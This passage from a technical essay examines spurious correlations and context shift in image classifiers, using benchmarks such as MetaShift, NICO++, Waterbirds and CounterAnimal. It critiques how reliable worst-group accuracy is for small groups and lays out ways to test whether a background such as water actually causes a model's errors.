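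DFR gains 20 points over ERM on Waterbirds but nothing on MetaShift. The main reason is probably that class and context are much less correlated in this version of MetaShift. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.41 for MetaShift. MetaShift's smallest training group is also larger, with 196 images compared with 56 in Waterbirds. ERM already does fairly well on such data, so a better method has little room to improve on it.

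ReWeightCRT's lead over ERM on MetaShift, 85.1 ± 0.4 against 82.1 ± 0.8, could be due to which photographs happen to be in the test set. The ± covers only variation between training runs, all tested on the same photographs. In SubpopBench's MetaShift results, some methods have worst-group scores of exactly 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6% with no variation between runs, which correspond to 53, 54 or 55 right answers out of 65. The worst group therefore probably has 65 test photographs. With that many, ReWeightCRT's 3-point lead amounts to two photographs, and the standard error of a score is nearly 5 points.

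On this version of MetaShift, LfF is the only method whose score clearly differs from the rest, and it does worse than ERM. The other 15 alternatives to ERM score between 79.0% and 85.1%, a difference of four photographs.

Group labels matter for some methods. Without context labels, LISA, the method by Yao and colleagues that blends images across contexts, has exactly the same scores as Mixup because it can use only class labels. With context labels, it scored 84.1% on MetaShift, compared with 82.6% for ERM, which is again a difference of one photograph.

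### A worst group of a few photographs

SubpopBench's version of NICO++ has 360 groups, one for each combination of its 60 classes and six contexts. Yang and colleagues took the data from the training data of one track of a NICO++ competition. When the methods had access to context labels, ERM's accuracy was 84.5% on average and 37.6% on the worst group. The worst-group figure is calculated from very few photographs, so it may not reflect a serious failure.

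Yang and colleagues aimed for 50 test photographs per group, or 18,000 in total. The test set has 17,483, so some groups must be smaller. In a group of 50, each photograph counts for 2 percentage points, so a method can score 32% or 34% but not 33.3%. Yet ReWeightCRT and a similar method, CRT, both scored 33.3 ± 0.0. A group of fewer than 50 photographs can produce that score only if its size is divisible by three. The group could have 12 photographs with four classified correctly, or as few as three with one classified correctly.

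Three different methods also share a score of 30.6 ± 2.3. Two runs at 33.3% and one at 25% would average 30.6%, with a standard error of 2.3. In another experiment with 11 pretrained networks and three training methods, 26 of the 33 worst-group scores were exactly 30.0%, 33.3%, 40.0% or 50.0%. A group of 50 could produce three of these values, but it would be odd for large groups to produce the same few scores so often. The scores probably come from a few very small groups. In a group of ten photographs, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 15 points.

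Taking the lowest of 360 scores also exaggerates the failure. Suppose every group had 50 test photographs and the network had an 84% chance of getting each one right. The standard error for a group would be about 5 points, and the lowest of the 360 groups would still score about 68% by chance. Chance can't easily explain a score of 37.6%, so some groups must be harder. The smallest groups are likely candidates, because they are also the ones missing from training.

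Mixup's results show how unreliable the ranking is. It beat ERM by 5 points, 42.7% to 37.6%, when context labels were available, and lost by 5 points when they weren't. Neither method uses these labels during training, so the difference must come from how Yang and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point. When labels were available, they made these choices using worst-group accuracy on the test set, to estimate the best each method could do. Across methods, choosing the stopping point by worst-class accuracy instead lowered scores by an average of 5.3 points on NICO++ and 1.5 on MetaShift.

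Yang and colleagues also retrained the image part of CLIP, a vision-language model that had learned from 400 million pictures paired with captions. With ERM, its worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was 33.3%, the same as for a network of the same design pretrained on ImageNet. The score is too coarse for this tie to show that the two are equally good.

A better summary would be accuracy on the pooled photographs from the lowest-scoring tenth of the groups. To avoid choosing groups that scored low by chance, a researcher would select them using half of the test images and measure accuracy on the other half. Average accuracy on NICO++ is precise enough to compare methods, and by that measure Mixup scored 84.0%, half a point below ERM.

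### Training for combinations that are missing

The methods tested in SubpopBench gave no consistent gains when some test groups were absent from training. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) propose a method for the case where the training set includes every class and every context but not every combination of the two.

Suppose the training set has indoor cats, outdoor cats and outdoor dogs, but no indoor dogs. A network trained by ERM to predict the animal and the setting together learns to give indoor dogs a probability of zero. Compositional risk minimization (CRM) gives the animal y and the setting a separate terms, called energies, and adds them to score each combination for an image x:

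$$\text{score}(y,a)=-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)+\log p(y,a)-B(y,a)$$

Here p(y, a) is the combination's proportion in the training data, and B is an adjustable offset for each combination. After training, CRM replaces p with the proportions expected in the test data, or with equal proportions if those are unknown. It also calculates the offset for the missing combination from the others.

The energies for an indoor dog follow from the three groups that the network has seen:

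$$\text{dog(indoor)}=\text{dog(outdoor)}-\text{cat(outdoor)}+\text{cat(indoor)}$$

Subtracting the outdoor cat from the outdoor dog cancels the outdoor setting and leaves the difference between the animals. Adding that difference to the indoor cat gives the indoor dog. Mahajan and colleagues prove that the method can extrapolate to any combination built this way, with weights that add up to 1, and that extrapolation beyond these combinations is not guaranteed.

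This result shows which splits suit CRM. If contexts are labeled only by setting, the training set in MetaShift's hardest dog task has indoor cats and outdoor dogs. No weighted sum of these two groups gives an indoor dog, because the training data don't show which differences come from the animal and which from the setting. If each object is its own context, "shelf" never appears in training, so CRM has learned no energy for it. SubpopBench's NICO++ suits CRM better because a class that lacks training images in one context usually has some in others.

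The proof also assumes that animal and setting contribute separate energies, and that images of each combination look the same in training and test. The first assumption may fail when the setting changes how the animal looks. For example, often only a dog's head is visible when it is in water, and a network may not learn to expect this from images of dogs elsewhere or of other things in water.

To test CRM on NICO++, a researcher should pool the test photographs from all the missing combinations and compare CRM's accuracy on them with ERM's. If there were 30 such combinations with 30 photographs each, the standard error would be less than 2 points, compared with about 15 for a worst group of ten photographs. The comparison should also use current networks, since the NICO++ and SubpopBench rankings date from 2022 and 2023 and are mostly for ResNet-50.

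## Checking that context caused the errors

Suppose a classifier trained on dogs on grass, on beaches and at home does badly on dog(water), the set of photographs of dogs in water. The water caused an error if the classifier would have recognized the same dog, just as visible, somewhere else. Sorted photographs don't include a matching picture of that dog elsewhere, so a researcher has to test the other explanations one at a time. The dogs in water may be harder to see or look different from other dogs. Pretraining may also have affected how well the network recognizes dogs in water.

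### Dogs that are hard to see

A swimming dog is mostly under water, and a caged dog is behind bars, so even a classifier trained on hundreds of similar photographs would get some of these wrong. To check whether this explains the errors, researchers can train such a classifier with the same network and the same number of images, but include other photographs from dog(water). If this in-context model also scores low, the photographs are hard to classify, and the change of context isn't the main problem.

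The other animals in the in-context model's training set must be in water too. If only the dogs are, the model could score well by using water to predict "dog", without recognizing any dogs. The oracle in the NICO++ experiments avoids this because all the classes share the common contexts.

Water is a hard context in NICO++. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, trained a ResNet-50 with ERM and tested it on six contexts absent from its training data. Its accuracy was lowest on water whether it started from ordinary ImageNet weights (72.4%, against an average of 77.5%), from weights learned without labels (64.3% against 71.1%) or from random weights (41.4% against 49.1%). The water photographs are probably hard in themselves, but the model had not trained on water in any of these tests, so confirming this would require testing a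 model that had.

An in-context model doesn't show what makes the photographs hard. One possible cause is the size of the object, which is easy to check in MetaShift because Visual Genome has a box around each annotated object. The area of the box divided by the area of the picture gives the share that the object fills. Liang and Zou shrink every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so a dog whose square box fills 2% of the picture ends up about 32 pixels across. They also train on random crops, which can cut out a small dog and leave a picture of a lake labelled "dog". A classifier could therefore learn to rely on context because the objects are small, and small objects could also cause errors directly.

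To match two subsets on size, a researcher can sort the photographs into size ranges b, measure the accuracy a_b on dogs in water within each range, and weight it by w_b, the share of the dogs on grass that fall in that range:

$$\text{matched accuracy}=\sum_b w_b\,a_b$$

In this invented example, the classifier does better on grass at both sizes, but the dogs in water are also smaller:

| | Share of dogs in water | Accuracy in water | Share of dogs on grass | Accuracy on grass |
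|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dogs | 60% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Large dogs | 40% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| All dogs | 100% | 62% | 100% | 84% |

The matched accuracy in water is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%. Size therefore accounts for 12 points of the 22-point accuracy gap between water and grass, but not the other 10.

Bounding boxes don't measure blur, and their size may not show that part of an object is hidden. The box around a swimming dog may cover only its head, while a dog behind bars has a box of normal size. The positions of the boxes can help. A box that touches the edge of the picture suggests that part of the dog is outside the frame, and if a fence's box overlaps the dog's, the fence may be in front of the dog. NICO has no bounding boxes, so a researcher would have to run an object detector to get them, and the detector may miss the same dogs that the classifier does.

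### Dogs that look different

A clearly visible dog can still be unlike the dogs in the training set. Retrievers are probably more common in lakes than on sofas, and wet fur looks different from dry fur. These differences can lower accuracy even if the classifier ignores the water.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal dataset from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They removed by hand any photographs in which the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the picture, which deals with much of the visibility problem. They then labelled the backgrounds and compared a CLIP model's accuracy on each animal across them. CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures, classifies a photograph by finding the best match among captions such as "a photo of a vulture". Wang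 and colleagues kept 45 animals for which CLIP's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group, giving 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

Five of the animals show how much can change along with the background:

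| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | water | 93.6% | earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute these drops to the backgrounds, but some of the animals also change pose. The vultures go from flying with their wings spread to perching in trees, usually with their wings folded, and the flamingos go from standing in water to flying. Pose may account for a good part of the vultures' 46-point drop, the largest of the five. The polar bears are a better test of the background because a bear can stand in much the same way on snow and on grass.

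An animal's colour can also change with its background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal to build tasks with two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens. Each animal has only one background in training, and the test includes the reverse pairings. The paper argues that any model that relies on the background will fail badly on this test. That is true, but a model can also fail without relying on the background. Ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown in summer. If the training set shows them only on snow and the test shows them on grass, a classifier that ignored the snow and learned to recognize ptarmigans by their white colour would probably mistake the brown ones for prairie chickens.

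To check for this, a researcher can compare photographs in which the animal looks the same but the surroundings differ, such as vultures perched in trees and on rocks. For dogs, the researcher could label the breed and pose in a few hundred photographs and apply the same weighting as for size. A classifier trained on ImageNet's dog breeds would label the breeds faster, but its mistakes may also depend on the background.

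### Networks that already know the context

The network in MetaShift's shelf experiment was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs in many settings, so dog(shelf) is new only relative to the 400 training photographs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that using a pretrained model brings its whole pretraining dataset into the experiment.

Models trained on web pictures may have learned from the test photographs. Visual Genome's photographs come from the overlap between COCO and YFCC100M, a large Flickr collection that NICO's builders also used. NICO's photographs could all be found through search engines.

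Pretraining usually makes a shift look milder than it is, because the network has already learned about contexts that the researcher left out of the training data. It can also cause a low score on one context. If the pretraining pictures include many dogs on grass but few in water, the network may score lower on dog(water) whichever contexts the researcher trains on.

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect by training only the last layer of a pretrained network, which leaves its features unchanged. With weights learned from labelled ImageNet pictures, this gave 74.1% on NICO++, compared with 76.1% when they trained the whole network. Training only the last layer did slightly better on grass and outdoor photographs. The ImageNet weights had therefore supplied most of what the network needed for the new contexts. With weights learned from unlabelled pictures, training only the last layer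 gave 58.0% and training the whole network gave 71.1%, so the NICO++ training photographs contributed much more to the result.

They interpret the strong performance of the unchanged features as a sign that test information has leaked in through pretraining, but ImageNet may simply teach good general features. As evidence of leakage, they report that on PACS, training only the last layer does worst on the sketches, which are least like ImageNet's photographs. This result fits both explanations, because general features learned from photographs should also be less useful for sketches.

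Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from weights learned without labels. Pretraining without labels still uses pictures, so the network may still have seen plenty of dogs in water. Random weights avoid both the labels and the pictures, but accuracy is much lower. ERM's average accuracy on NICO++ was 49.1% from random weights and 77.5% from ImageNet weights, although the first experiment held out two contexts at a time and the second only one. This 28-point difference doesn't measure leakage, because a network that starts from random weights would also do worse on familiar contexts. A better check is to compare the shifted model with the in-context model from each starting point. If the gap between them is much wider from random weights, pretraining was hiding part of the shift's effect.

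The starting weights also affect which training method looks best. On NICO++, Mixup beat ERM by 1.4 points when training started from ImageNet weights and by 9.7 points when it started from random weights. CORAL was 1.8 points ahead of ERM with ImageNet weights but 0.2 behind with random ones. Across ten methods, the ranking from ImageNet weights had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking from random weights, compared with about 0.6 for weights learned without labels.

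Researchers can check a web-trained model by removing suspect pictures from its training data and training it again. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) did this with a collection of 200 million web pictures, removing those closest to six ImageNet test sets until the rest were about as similar to the tests as ImageNet's own training pictures are. The largest relative drops in accuracy were 11% on a set of sketches and 6% on a set of artistic and other renditions. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's performance on those tests. But this method removes particular pictures rather than whole contexts, so the retrained model could still have been trained on thousands of other pictures of dogs in water.

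### Contexts that are hard for CLIP and for ImageNet models

If CLIP and ImageNet models had learned different habits from their different training pictures, they should find different contexts hard. CounterAnimal allows a one-sided test of this, because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using CLIP and then tried ImageNet models on them:

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
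| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the backgrounds | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's web data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

(LAION-400M and LAION-2B are collections of captioned web pictures.)

The first row overstates the typical drop because its backgrounds were the best and worst for that particular model, partly by chance. The other CLIP and ImageNet models that Wang and colleagues tested all lost between 8 and 24 points.

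Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds, and that CounterAnimal captures habits specific to CLIP. The last two rows support this, since the networks are about equally accurate on the easy photographs but the ImageNet model loses 5 points less. However, the ResNet-50 loses almost as much as the CLIP model above it. Most of the drop is therefore common to both kinds of model, even though ImageNet models were not used to choose the backgrounds.

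More web data didn't help much either. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points for ViT-L/14, and from 20.9 to 20.0 for the smaller ViT-B/16.

A shared drop could mean that both kinds of model learned the same association, such as polar bears with snow, or that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons. The same ambiguity affects *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which compared images with strong and weak cues from the background and similar sources. Classes with large gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. A researcher has to change the photographs to separate the two explanations.

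### Covering the surroundings or the dog

Accuracy below chance can suggest that context caused the errors, even before anyone edits a picture. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell crabs from spiders and correctly classified only about 42% of the spiders on beaches. If the spiders were merely hard to see, accuracy would fall towards 50%, the result of guessing, but not below it. The beach probably biased CLIP towards "crab", although a general bias towards "crab" would produce the same result, as with the cats and dogs in MetaShift. Testing CLIP on spiders in other places would distinguish the two explanations.

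A more direct test is to cover the background, which should restore accuracy if the background caused the drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried this on CounterAnimal. They used a segmentation model to outline the animal, replaced everything outside it with grey, and enlarged the animal to fill the frame. CLIP's drop in accuracy from the easy to the hard group shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

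So more than half of the drop remained without any background. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify. Folded wings could explain the remaining gap, and so could a segmentation model that cuts out a vulture less cleanly from branches than from the sky. The background doesn't account for all of the 6.5 points that disappeared either, because enlarging the animals also evened out their sizes. *SwordBench* still treats the full drop as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background. CLIP probably does, but less than the full drop suggests.

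The choice of mask can bias this test. A picture often contains several objects, and in their main results Rubinstein and colleagues kept whichever one gave the correct class the highest probability. With only two classes, trying several objects gives the classifier several chances to be right. On Waterbirds, choosing the object this way raised worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%, while choosing it without using the correct class raised accuracy only to 86.8%. On CounterAnimal, the choice made little difference (8.5 points against 8.8). With MetaShift, a researcher can avoid the problem by using the annotated box to choose the object.

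The opposite test covers the dog and leaves the surroundings. If the classifier still gives the same wrong answer, the surroundings were enough to produce it. It's better to cover the dog's whole bounding box, because a mask that follows the outline still shows the dog's shape.

A gentler version adds random noise to the background and leaves the object untouched. In one example from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), this reduced CLIP's accuracy on a class from 84.6% to 30.8%. But a network may fail on any picture that looks strange, including one with a noisy or grey background. The researcher should therefore make the same change to photographs from a familiar context and measure how much accuracy falls.

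### Swapping the background

Moving a dog to a new background keeps its breed, pose and size the same. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, where the same birds appear on different backgrounds, so differences between the birds can't explain a drop in accuracy. CLIP recognized 88.3% of the waterbirds over water but 70.1% over land, and 99.1% of the landbirds over land but 90.5% over water.

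However, this brings back all the flaws of pasted images. A duck cut out of a lake may have no visible legs, so pasting it onto grass makes an unrealistic picture. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, most of the drop in accuracy appeared even when the new background suited the object. A fair comparison therefore uses only pasted pictures, for example with each dog pasted onto both new water and new grass.

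It also matters which objects get which backgrounds. One dataset in *Corner Cases* (2025) places nine dog breeds and the box turtle on backgrounds from classes such as canoe and volleyball, with one background class for each animal. A low score for one breed could then come from the breed or from its background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids this by using the same set of generated backgrounds for all 33 of its classes. The generated backgrounds may have flaws, but all the classes share them.

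### A worked diagnosis: dogs in water

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher trains a classifier, the shifted model, on photographs of ten kinds of animal, none of them in water, and checks the photographs by hand for water that the tags missed. The shifted model recognizes 90% of new photographs of dogs on grass, but only 60% of 400 photographs of dogs in water. The researcher then trains a second classifier, the in-context model, on the same number of photographs, including all ten animals in water but none of the test photographs.

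Covering the surroundings of the dogs on grass lowers the shifted model's accuracy from 90% to 85%, so the covering itself costs about 5 points. The results for the dogs in water could follow several patterns:

| Shifted model | In-context model | Shifted model, surroundings covered | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 56% | The dogs are hard to see |
| 60% | 85% | 80% | The water |
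| 60% | 85% | 56% | The dogs look unfamiliar |
| 60% | 75% | 70% | Half visibility, half water |

If the in-context model scores 62%, training on animals in water has hardly helped. With 400 photographs, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the two models may be equally good. Covering the water doesn't help either. The researcher should now match the dogs on size and count how many show only a head.

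An in-context score of 85% means that a network can learn to recognize most of these dogs, but it doesn't show whether the shifted model lacked experience with water or with wet, half-submerged dogs. Covering the surroundings distinguishes the two. If accuracy rises to 80%, or 85% after correcting for the accuracy lost by covering, the water caused about 25 of the 30 points lost. If it stays near 56%, the water wasn't the problem, and photographs of wet dogs on land might help more than photographs of other animals in water.

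Real results will often look more like the last row. In that row, even the in-context model scores 15 points below the score on grass, so the photographs themselves probably account for those points. The other 15 points of the drop disappear when the researcher covers the water and allows for the accuracy lost by covering part of the image.

That allowance assumes that covering the background lowers accuracy as much for dogs in water as for dogs on grass. It may lower accuracy more when only a dog's head is left. Testing the in-context model on the same covered pictures would give a better estimate of the drop, because that model was trained on pictures with water and removing the water shouldn't help it much.

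If the water is the cause, covering the dogs shows how it causes errors. The shifted model got 160 of the 400 photographs wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer for 120 of them with the dog covered, the model associates the water, or something else in the scene, with a particular animal. If its answers vary widely, the water probably just interferes with recognizing the dog.

The researcher should also repeat the comparison with models trained from random weights, if there are enough photographs. Suppose the in-context model leads by 2 points when training starts from ImageNet weights, as in the first row, but by 20 when it starts from random weights. The dogs would still be hard to see, but the 2-point lead would no longer be evidence that water makes little difference, because the ImageNet network may have learned about dogs in water during pretraining.
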